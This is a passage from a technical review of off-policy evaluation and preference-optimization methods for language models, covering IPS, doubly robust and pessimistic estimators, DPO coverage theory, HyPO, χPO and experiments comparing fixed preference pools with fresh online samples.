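### Long texts and unavailable probabilities

For long responses, correct weights average 1 in theory, but in a finite pool nearly all of them can be close to zero. The doubly robust estimator's correction then almost disappears, leaving mostly the reward model's estimate. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) avoids probability ratios by comparing responses as points in a semantic space. It weights the old responses so that their distribution matches the new model's as closely as possible, then uses these weights to correct scores from a group of small language models acting as judges. This works if the judges make similar errors on responses with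 similar meanings.

They tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. The table shows the average error in the estimated win rates of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. "No weights" means correcting the automatic scores by their average error on the old responses. IPS and the doubly robust estimator used weights from a classifier because the models' probabilities were unavailable.

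| Estimator | GPT-4, embeddings | GPT-3.5, embeddings | GPT-4, word counts | GPT-3.5, word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.322 |
| No weights | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

OTROPE had or tied for the lowest error in every column. But representing texts by word counts instead of learned embeddings reduced the doubly robust estimator's error for GPT-4 from 0.088 to 0.023, a larger improvement than switching to OTROPE gave. When the small judges decided by majority vote, the doubly robust estimator with word counts was slightly more accurate than OTROPE for GPT-4.

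Ratios are even harder to use for agents that act over many steps. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) instead trains a simulator on old interactions and runs the new agent inside it. This avoids ratios but, like the direct method, depends on how accurate the learned model is.

### From estimates to safe updates

An estimator that is accurate for one fixed policy can fail when a developer searches for the policy with the highest estimate. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) gives an example, restated here in terms of scores. There are 100 possible outputs, and the correct one scores 2 while the rest score 1. The logging policy picks uniformly, and each input appears once in the log. A policy that repeats every recorded output gets a weight of 100 on each record and an IPS estimate of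 at least 100, though no policy's true score can exceed 2. If the scores are 0 and −1 instead, a policy that avoids every recorded output gets an estimate of 0, the highest possible score.

Self-normalization keeps the estimate within the range of the scores, but it can also fail. According to *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024), a policy that can act outside the logging policy's support may raise its self-normalized estimate by moving probability away from the logged data, which shrinks the denominator.

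Counterfactual risk minimization adds a penalty for uncertainty. With scores between 0 and 1, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(w_i s_i)}{n}},$$

where the weights are clipped and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, derive it from a lower bound that holds for all candidate policies at once with high probability. Suppose one policy has an estimated value of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.02, and another has 0.75 with a standard error of 0.10. With $\lambda = 1$ the objective prefers the first, by 0.68 to 0.65. The range of the scores matters because probability moved outside the pool counts as zero, which should be the worst possible score and not the best.

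Rankings need a different penalty because the probability of any particular list is tiny. *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (2023) penalizes a new ranker for distributing users' attention over documents differently from the old one. The penalty shrinks as clicks accumulate. The method's safety guarantee depends on a correct model of how users click.

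Proximal ranking policy optimization (PRPO) drops that assumption. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024), in *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, start from a document's weight in the ranking metric under the new ranker, $\omega(d)$, and under the old one, $\omega_0(d)$. With $r(d)$ as the document's estimated relevance, scaled by $\omega_0(d)$, the objective adds up

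$$\begin{cases}\min\big(\omega(d)/\omega_0(d),\,\epsilon_+\big)\,r(d) & \text{if } r(d)\ge 0,\\[2pt] \max\big(\omega(d)/\omega_0(d),\,\epsilon_-\big)\,r(d) & \text{if } r(d)<0.\end{cases}$$

Under discounted cumulative gain, moving a document from rank 4 to rank 3 raises its weight by 16%. If $\epsilon_+ = 1.15$, moving it above rank 3 brings no further reward, however many clicks it received. Gupta and colleagues prove that suitable limits can keep the difference in performance between the old and new rankings below any chosen amount. Such limits restrict improvements as much as losses, so they widen the limits as data accumulate.

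In their simulations, the doubly robust estimator alone performed well below the old ranker with fewer than 100,000 queries, while PRPO matched the old ranker after about 500. They then made simulated users click mostly on irrelevant documents. With fixed limits, PRPO lost at most about 10% to 20% of its performance, depending on the dataset. The version with an uncertainty penalty got steadily worse as misleading clicks accumulated and its penalty faded. PRPO would also eventually lose its protection if its limits kept widening, so the guarantee against bad feedback requires fixed limits.

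A language-model version would first need a suitable quantity to limit. A document's weight in a ranking changes by moderate factors, but the probability of a whole response can change enormously even when each token's probability ratio is tightly limited. The KL divergence of the new policy $\pi$ from the logging policy $\mu$ is a better candidate. If scores lie between 0 and 1, replacing $\mu$ with $\pi$ changes the average score by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)/2}$, however the judges score the responses. A divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 0.1, but a divergence of 2 allows a change of 1, the whole range of scores. DPO's usual penalty measures distance from the reference policy, so it limits this change only if that policy also generated the pool.

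A penalty for uncertainty would also need the sampler's recorded probabilities and a variance estimate that can be updated during training without too much computation. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that computing the variance term in counterfactual risk minimization requires a pass over the entire dataset. For a language model, this means recomputing the probability of every stored response each time the estimate is updated.

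### When both models learn from the same pool

Double robustness is most reassuring when the reward model and the propensities have different sources of error. Developers often fit both to the same pool, so both tend to be wrong about the same rare responses. In the earlier example, suppose the fitted logging policy gives B a probability of 5% instead of the true 20%. Each record of B then has a weight of 16, and with the wrong reward model the doubly robust estimate is 1.30, well above the highest possible score. The direct method alone gives 0.66.

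A narrower pool can hide the problem. If the old model gives B only once in 1,000 responses, a pool of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no B. The reward model must then infer B's score from A's, and the correction cannot reveal an error in that score because every residual comes from A. If the pool contains a single B, its correct weight is 800, and one judge's yes or no changes the estimate by 0.8.

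*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) measured the effect of estimated propensities on a simpler problem, choosing which people should receive a treatment or a marketing offer. Replacing exact propensities with estimates raised the share of settings in which IPS failed from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, while the doubly robust estimator hardly changed. Poor propensity estimates also made the effective sample size a misleading warning sign that pointed in the wrong direction. Fitting and evaluating a policy on the same data introduced a separate bias that made the policy look too good. Using separate data for each step reduced this bias by 58% to 92% in tests with known effects. A developer who trains a model on a preference pool therefore needs other labels to evaluate it.

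Logs of everyday use can add another shared error, because people choose which model to use. Someone who likes short summaries may pick a model known for them and also rate it more generously. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, show that a small experiment with randomly assigned models can remove this bias if the developer can also rerun each model on stored prompts. The experiment provides unbiased scores and the reruns provide the responses, while the large log only makes the estimates more precise. Their proof requires that every kind of response in the reruns could also have appeared in the experiment.

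## What happens to responses the pool lacks

An importance weight multiplies an observation, so it cannot correct for a response that nobody sampled. The invariance argument avoided this problem with the assumption that every relevant response has support in the pool. When that assumption fails, something other than the labels must determine how likely the trained model is to give the missing responses.

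### Deficient support in logged data

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, studied the problem for systems that choose one action per request, such as recommenders. The logging policy $\mu$ supports an action if it chooses that action with nonzero probability. With $s$ as the average score of an action, the IPS estimate of a new policy's value has the expectation

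$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}(\pi)\big] = V(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_x\sum_{y\,:\,\mu(y\mid x)=0}\pi(y\mid x)\,s(x,y).$$

The missing term does not shrink with more data. Because IPS counts unsupported actions as zero, it overestimates the value of policies that use them when scores run from −1 to 0. Suppose a good policy uses only supported actions and has a value of −0.1. A bad policy puts 60% of its probability on unsupported actions that score −1, and its other actions contribute −0.1, so its value is −0.7. IPS counts only the −0.1, so it estimates the same value for both policies. If slightly more of the bad policy's losses came from unsupported actions, IPS would rank it above the good policy, even with unlimited data.

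Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies. The first forbids unsupported actions, which removes the bias but also rules out any good action that the logging policy never tried. This remedy requires the logging policy's probabilities for every new request, even after training.

The second approach assigns each unsupported action either the lowest possible score or a score predicted by a fitted model. The doubly robust estimator falls into this category because it has no observations to correct its predictions for unsupported actions.

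The third caps the total probability that the new policy may give to unsupported actions. The log provides a way to measure that probability, because the average importance weight has the expectation

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i\mid x_i)}\right] = 1 - (\text{probability that } \pi \text{ gives to unsupported actions}).$$

In a large log, an average weight of 0.7 therefore indicates that the new policy would choose unsupported actions 30% of the time.

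In experiments on image classification and credit-card data, Sachdeva and colleagues set every propensity below 0.01 to zero and varied the share of unsupported actions. The cap and the doubly robust estimator did well on both datasets. When the fitted model received fewer input features, the doubly robust estimator got much worse, while the cap, which doesn't use a fitted model, was unaffected. Forbidding unsupported actions did poorly, probably because it often removed the best ones. The researchers recommend the cap. All three remedies work from a fixed log, and only new labels would show how good the missing actions are.

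### Full support on paper

A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every response some probability, because the softmax function that produces its token probabilities never outputs zero. Many samplers cut off unlikely tokens, which gives some responses zero probability and so makes the support deficient. A finite pool has much the same problem even without a cut-off, because it is likely to miss rare responses. If a model gives a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts, a set of four candidates has a 0.4% chance of containing it. A developer would need about 700 samples for an even chance of getting one such answer to a given prompt.

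The check based on average weights does not help with long responses, because its error bound depends on the smallest propensity among supported responses. A response of 100 tokens with an average token probability of 0.5 has a propensity of about $8\times10^{-31}$. With a minimum that low, the bound would require more than $10^{62}$ records to give 95% confidence within a margin of 0.1. In a pool of realistic size, a low average is therefore not evidence of missing support.

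### What the DPO loss leaves undetermined

IPS at least gives missing responses a definite score. The DPO loss gives them none. In this example, the pool contains comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$ but none with $y_3$:

| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 |
| First candidate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Second candidate | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 3.8 |

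Both candidates make $y_1$ four times as likely as $y_2$, so their DPO losses are identical for any labels and any $\beta$. But the first never generates $y_3$, while the second generates it 90% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the first candidate's implied reward for $y_3$ is minus infinity, and the second's is 6.3 higher than its implied reward for $y_1$. Because the pool lacks $y_3$, it provides no evidence for or against either candidate's reward for that response.

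The KL divergences in the last column (in nats) differ between the candidates. RLHF penalizes this divergence and estimates it on responses that the current model generates. Nine in ten samples from the second candidate would be $y_3$, and each would contribute a term of $\log(0.9/0.01) = 4.5$ to the average. DPO is derived from the same penalized objective, but its loss compares the policy with the reference only on stored responses.

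A penalty on the model's own samples cannot tell whether $y_3$ is any good. It only makes a large, unsupported move towards $y_3$ expensive.

### How much coverage DPO and RLHF need

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this difference into theorems. They assume that the reference policy wrote the pool, and they use two definitions of coverage. Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

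$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}.$$

Coverage within a KL ball requires such a bound, $C_\varepsilon$, only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $\varepsilon$. In the example, a policy that always gives $y_3$ has a ratio of 1/0.01, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}} = 100$. Policies within 0.2 nats of the reference can give $y_3$ at most about 12% of the time, so $C_{0.2}$ is about 12. For long texts, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is extremely large.

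Global coverage is sufficient for DPO. Let $J$ be the true reward minus the KL penalty, $\pi^*$ the policy that maximizes it, and $\epsilon$ the mean squared error of DPO's implied rewards on the pool. Song and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\epsilon}\big).$$

The shortfall is at most the average error in reward differences over pairs with one response from $\pi^*$ and one from the DPO policy. Each such pair is at most $C_{\mathrm{glo}}^2$ times as frequent as in the pool, so the mean squared error is at most $C_{\mathrm{glo}}^2$ times its value on the pool, and the root mean squared error is at most $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ times its value there.

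Global coverage is also necessary for such a guarantee. Suppose the reference and the pool cover only $y_1$ and $y_2$, so that the optimal policy divides all its probability between them. Lowering both implied rewards by 0.01 leaves them almost exactly right on the pool, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905. The remaining 9.5% of the probability has to go to $y_3$. Because the reference gives $y_3$ zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and $J$ is minus infinity. IPO can fail in the same way even at the exact minimum of its loss, because that loss fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$.

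The proof shows that these losses permit moving 9.5% of the probability to $y_3$, but not that gradient descent would do so in DPO, which starts from the reference policy. A softmax model also never gives a response exactly zero probability, so the penalty would be large rather than infinite.

For RLHF, coverage within a KL ball is enough if the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$. The formula for the RLHF optimum then implies that the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R'/\beta$, so the bound above holds with $C_{2R'/\beta}$ in place of $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$.

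This result requires fresh samples and bounded rewards, but no new labels. Song and colleagues acknowledge that an unbounded reward model could make RLHF fail on the same example, but developers usually clip or normalize rewards. The guarantee can still be weak. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the ball has a radius of 20 nats, and the optimal policy can make a response up to $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, times as likely as the reference does. Tang and colleagues directly tested the separate question of whether poor coverage explains why online training often beats offline training in practice.

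### HyPO: a penalty on the model's own samples

Song and colleagues add the missing penalty to DPO in a method called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Each update computes the first term on a batch of stored pairs. For the second term, the model generates two new responses to each prompt, and the method compares their probabilities under the current and reference policies. The method doesn't require labels for these responses or use a reward model.

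The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts, averaged over three runs, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Win rate: DPO | Win rate: HyPO | KL from reference: DPO | KL from reference: HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO also stayed closer to the reference when the researchers repeated the data for five epochs. Its win rates were still below published PPO results, so regularization accounts for only part of what RLHF gains from fresh samples. PPO also scores its samples with a reward model, and Song and colleagues suggest that this model may generalize better than DPO's implied rewards.

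In a chat experiment with UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations graded out of 10, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. HyPO also penalized long responses in this experiment, which may account for some of the difference between the methods. HyPO took 18 hours to train, compared with 3 for DPO.

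### Why chosen responses become less likely

DPO often makes both the chosen and the rejected responses less likely, as Vu and colleagues found with human speech recordings. Because probabilities add up to one, the lost probability must go to other responses.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive how one training step changes the two responses. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of their log-probabilities, which record how each model parameter affects them. For a small step, the changes are proportional to

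$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\!\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \propto g_w\!\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

The gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses grows by $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are their gradients. This is never negative, but the chosen response can still lose probability. If both gradients point in the same direction and have lengths 1 and 2, the chosen response's log-probability changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected one's by 2 − 4 = −2. Similar responses tend to have similar gradients, so this happens most easily when the two responses are alike.

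In a small test, Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to calculate 11 × 12 and sampled 500 responses. They trained the model with DPO on five correct and five incorrect responses, leaving out the model's most likely response. The correct responses became more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, as intended. But the omitted response also became more likely, although no comparison favored it.

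Such a gain can be desirable. Song and colleagues describe a case in which the best response is missing and the model finds it by extrapolation. (Their printed reward weights make the missing response the worst one, so the version here uses different weights.) Rewards depend on two features, and $y_2$ lies halfway between $y_1$ and $y_3$ in both. The rewards are 1, 2 and 3, and the pool compares only $y_1$ and $y_2$. A model that is linear in the features learns from these comparisons that $y_3$ must be one point better than $y_2$. From a uniform reference with $\beta = 1$, DPO then gives these probabilities:

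| Response | Reward | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$, rejected more often | 1 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| $y_2$, chosen more often | 2 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| $y_3$, not in the pool | 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The response chosen more often becomes less likely because the model has correctly learned that a better one exists. If the true reward of $y_3$ were −3, the pool, the loss and the trained policy would be the same.

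Song and colleagues also simulated both situations. In one simulation, 100 responses were described by 16 shared features, and only half were in the pool. DPO and a reinforcement learning method both found the best missing response while the chosen responses became less likely. In the other, 500 responses had no shared features. DPO still raised the average probability of the missing responses, but the data gave no information about which of them were good. Falling likelihoods alone therefore do not show whether training is going well.

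### Pessimism through the chi-squared divergence

A cautious developer can rate a response lower when the pool holds less evidence about it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to enforce this caution. Consider a policy that assigns 1% probability to a response that has probability $e^{-50}$ under the reference policy, and otherwise copies the reference. Its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.44, although it makes the response about $5\times10^{19}$ times as likely.

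Huang and colleagues measure coverage for one policy at a time:

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

Apart from a constant shift and scale, this is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. It bounds how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. If $e(y)$ is the error for response $y$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

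$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}|e(y)| = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}|e(y)|\right] \le \sqrt{C^\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e(y)^2\big]}.$$

The two candidates with equal DPO losses have $C^\pi$ values of 1.4 and 81, so a typical error can grow by a factor of at most 1.2 under the first and 9 under the second. For the policy with a KL divergence of 0.44, $C^\pi$ is about $5\times10^{17}$, which makes the bound useless.

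Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) penalizes both divergences at once. In practice, this changes one line of DPO, where $\log z$ becomes

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z, \qquad z = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

With the added $z$ term, a moderate increase in probability is enough to express a large reward. If rewards span one point and $\beta = 0.1$, χPO's optimal policy makes a response at most 11 times as likely as the reference does, compared with up to 22,000 times for DPO's. χPO also clips the difference between the two responses, because $z$ can be enormous for long texts.

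The theoretical guarantee requires good coverage only of the policy being matched. With a suitable $\beta$, the shortfall against any policy $\pi^*$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}/n}$ for a pool of $n$ pairs, whereas the bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the class. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a policy class that contains the optimum, and a pool sampled from the reference policy. Downloaded pools usually don't meet the last assumption.

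Huang and colleagues give an example with four responses. In this version, the reference gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.4, and their true rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The second and third are missing from the pool, and the reward model confuses them, so it scores the third at 1 and the second at 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policies come out as follows:

| Policy | First (reward 0.5) | Second (reward 1) | Third (reward 0, scored 1) | Average true reward |
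|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | 0.004% | 94% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72% | 0.2% | 26% | 0.36 |

DPO follows the wrong score almost completely, and every response in the pool becomes less likely. A larger $\beta$ would protect DPO from this. With the best $\beta$ for each method, the average reward is about 0.34 for DPO and 0.37 for χPO, though Huang and colleagues show that the difference matters more in larger versions of the example. They also show that another proposed remedy, adding an SFT loss to DPO, fails on this kind of problem.

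Their experiment trained Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the table gives the average win rates over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The large differences appear when regularization is weak or training is long. The same $\beta$ also penalizes χPO more heavily, so comparing rows at equal $\beta$ favors χPO. In the standard setting ($\beta = 0.05$, one epoch), the two methods are statistically indistinguishable. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) reaches the similar theoretical conclusion that the chi-squared penalty is better in the worst case, but that the two penalties differ little when policies stay close to the reference.

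Pessimism suppresses good responses along with bad ones. In the four-response example, χPO almost never gives the second response, even though it is the best. The ideal $\beta$ also depends on how well the pool covers good policies, which the developer does not know. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy from coverage of that policy alone. An algorithm would also need data comparing the policy with strong rivals, and those rivals may be missing from the pool.

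### Pessimistic reward models

Pessimism can also be built into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes an ordinary reward model on responses generated by the SFT model. At each step, the SFT model generates up to 128 responses to a prompt (usually 64). Training lowers the score of the response that the reward model rates highest, relative to a typical SFT response. A second term keeps the scores consistent with the stored comparisons, so a response keeps a high score mainly if the comparisons support it.

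They then trained Pythia 1B with PPO on each reward model. The table shows win rates against human summaries, with the KL divergence from the reference in brackets.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without the KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model found responses that the model overrated, and its summaries became very poor. The pessimistic reward model prevented this and produced a good policy far from the reference, so a large KL divergence does not always mean the policy is bad. Using both the pessimistic reward model and the KL penalty lowered the score by 4.8 points. The best result was only 0.6 points above ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, so the main benefit was that the penalty became unnecessary. The theoretical guarantee again applies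 only to comparisons with policies that the dataset covers.

### When a pool lacks people's values

These remedies control how a model treats responses missing from the pool, but none can reveal whether people would have preferred them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, judges who would prefer a faith-based one cannot express that preference.

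The team surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 language models on the same everyday prompts. They scored the results on two dimensions from research on world values. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. People's choices varied widely on both dimensions. The models' English answers were almost all secular-rational and self-expressive, in a range that contained only 41% of people's scores.

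Temperature sampling draws each candidate independently. At a temperature of 1, an average of 15% of four-candidate sets across the models contained at least one traditional response, and 30% contained at least one survival-oriented response. Choosing tokens more randomly did not reliably increase the variety of values in the responses.

In negatively correlated sampling, including one kind of response in a set makes similar ones less likely. A simple prompt did this by asking a model to write four responses representing diverse values. The figures rose to 60% for traditional responses and 53% for survival-oriented ones, although the prompt named neither value. The models could write such responses but rarely did by default.

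Zhang and colleagues then tested what a model could learn from each kind of pool. All three pools used prompts from PRISM, a public preference dataset about values and controversial topics. One contained independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, another contained negatively correlated samples from the same model, and the third contained PRISM's original responses from 21 models. A judge based on GPT-4o labeled the pairs four times, each time favoring one of the four values. The team trained two Llama models on these labels with SFT, DPO and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, and the same judge compared the trained models with the original ones.

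| Pool | Win rate for the favored value after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Independent samples, one model | Close to chance |
| Independent samples, 21 models | Close to chance |
| Negatively correlated samples, one model | About 70% to 90% |

The two pools of independent samples failed even for secular-rational and self-expressive values, which the models already favored, because comparing candidates gives no information about a value they all share. Using 21 models did not help because their responses had the same tendencies. The judge agreed with hand labels 86% of the time on one dimension and 78% on the other. Because the judge supplied both the labels and the scores, the experiment shows that the pool determines whether a model can learn a given preference, but it does not show that people would like the trained models better.

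The researchers used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. Its candidate responses were not drawn independently, so the importance weights derived earlier do not apply directly. The denominator of each weight would have to be the joint probability of both responses in a pair instead of the product of their separate probabilities.

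## Experiments comparing fixed pools with fresh samples

Collecting new responses during training often produces better models than using a fixed pool. Under the premises of the invariance argument, the difference should be small because the source of the responses does not change the best policy. Experiments can measure the difference directly, but many change several things at once.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

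The fixed-pool run and the fresh-sample run need the same starting model, prompts and loss. Comparing PPO with DPO doesn't meet this condition because it changes both the loss and the source of the responses.

Labels are harder to match across the two runs. Fresh responses need labels during training, and people are too slow to provide them, so a model usually does. If that model learned from comparisons that the offline run never sees, the online run has extra information about what judges prefer. Experimenters can avoid this by training the labeller only on the offline run's pool, or by using one external reward model to label the responses for both runs. The number of labels can still differ. With 10,000 prompts and one pair per prompt, five passes over a fixed pool reuse the same 10,000 labels, while five rounds of fresh pairs use 50,000.

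Experiments should also compare the two runs at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Quality usually rises and then falls as a policy moves away from the reference, because the policy starts to exploit errors in its labels. Comparing only the final models could therefore measure one run at its peak and the other well past it. Matching KL divergence does not equalize the resources the runs use, since online training also has to generate and label text.

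### The controlled study of 2024

Tang and colleagues designed their study around these requirements. They used four public datasets: OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and votes from Chatbot Arena. For each dataset, they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "gold" preference model on the human comparisons and used it to relabel the pool. From then on it took the place of human judges.
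2. For the offline run, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pool with the IPO loss.
3. For the online run, they trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same relabelled pool. The policy then generated new pairs, this smaller model labelled them, and the policy learned from them with the same IPO loss.
4. The gold model compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong baseline, which had trained online with the gold model as its labeller.

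Both runs therefore got all their information about the gold model's preferences from the same labels. The tuning favored offline training, for which Tang and colleagues tried three learning rates, three regularization strengths and two training lengths. They used one fixed setting for online training.

On all four datasets, the win rates of both the online and offline policies rose and then fell as KL divergence from the SFT model increased. The online policy reached a higher peak and was generally better at equal divergence. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

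### Shuffling the online run's data

The online policy had learned from different responses, which may have been better training data. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all 128,000 labeled pairs from the online run (32 per step for 4,000 steps). Training offline on these pairs in their original order is the same computation as the online run, and the training statistics of the two runs agreed to within about 0.1%.

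They then shuffled the pairs from the online run and trained offline on them. The prompts, responses and labels stayed the same. If the content of the data explained the gap, this run should have matched the online one. Overall, it did little better than training on the original pool, although on Chatbot Arena the shuffled data brought offline training much closer to the online result.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) compares offline DPO with iterative DPO, which alternates between training and sampling new pairs. Both used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and the preference model for iterative DPO started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policies. Iterative DPO did better, and the paper suggests that the separate preference model explains part of the gap. But the shuffled pool of Tang and colleagues also contained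 labels from such a model, and on most of their datasets those labels were not enough to close the gap.

The two runs differed in when each pair was used. In the online run, each pair comes from the policy as it is at that step. After shuffling, a pair from the end of the run may arrive at the beginning, when the policy would almost never produce such responses. The average loss over the saved pairs is the same in either order, so the performance gap must come from the path that training takes. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the data only slightly, however, performance stayed the same, and it fell clearly only with more shuffling.

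### A pool from the strong final policy

Shuffling also moves some of the weak responses from early in the run to the end of training, where they might do harm. To test this, Tang and colleagues generated a new pool with the final online policies. The gold model labelled both pools, so the new one differed from the original only in having better responses. Offline training on the new pool for 20,000 steps improved only slightly on the SFT model, and the win rate stayed low.

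They regard this as a failure of the theory behind IPO, which they read as predicting a policy better than the one that wrote the pool. They suspect that the assumption of full support is to blame. But the theory promises less than that. IPO maximizes the win rate against the logging policy $\mu$ minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reference, so a policy that copies $\mu$ scores

$$0.5 - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

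With $\tau = 0.1$, a strong $\mu$ that is 5 nats from the reference policy scores zero under this objective. A reference policy that wins only 10% of its comparisons with $\mu$ scores 0.1. The best policy under this objective can therefore be much weaker than $\mu$, even with full support and unlimited data.

Two more pools helped separate the responses' quality from their closeness to the starting model. One paired responses from the SFT model with responses from the online policy after 800 steps. The other paired the online policy's responses after 800 steps with its responses after 4,000. Offline training worked better on the pool that included SFT responses, although the other pool had better responses on both sides of each pair. A larger difference between the two responses in a pair did not reliably help.

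The original pool was also hard to improve on. Tang and colleagues had trained their SFT model on every chosen and rejected response in the four datasets, so the pool was close to what that model would write.

### Better classifiers, worse writers

A policy trained with IPO or DPO can also classify pairs of responses by picking the one whose probability has risen more relative to the reference policy. Offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the pairs in the pool correctly. Online policies classified less than 50% correctly but wrote better responses.

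Among the offline runs, accuracy on the pool had little correlation with win rate. A policy can rank a pair correctly even as both responses become less likely. The pool's chosen responses lost probability in every kind of training, and they lost the most in offline training. Online training does not use the pool's pairs and keeps shifting probability among responses that the policy currently generates.

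The separate preference models were more accurate than the policies, at about 70% to 90% on their training data. Their accuracy on the online run's new responses declined as the policy moved away from the original pool. No policy could classify pairs of its own responses significantly better than chance.

### Other losses and larger policies

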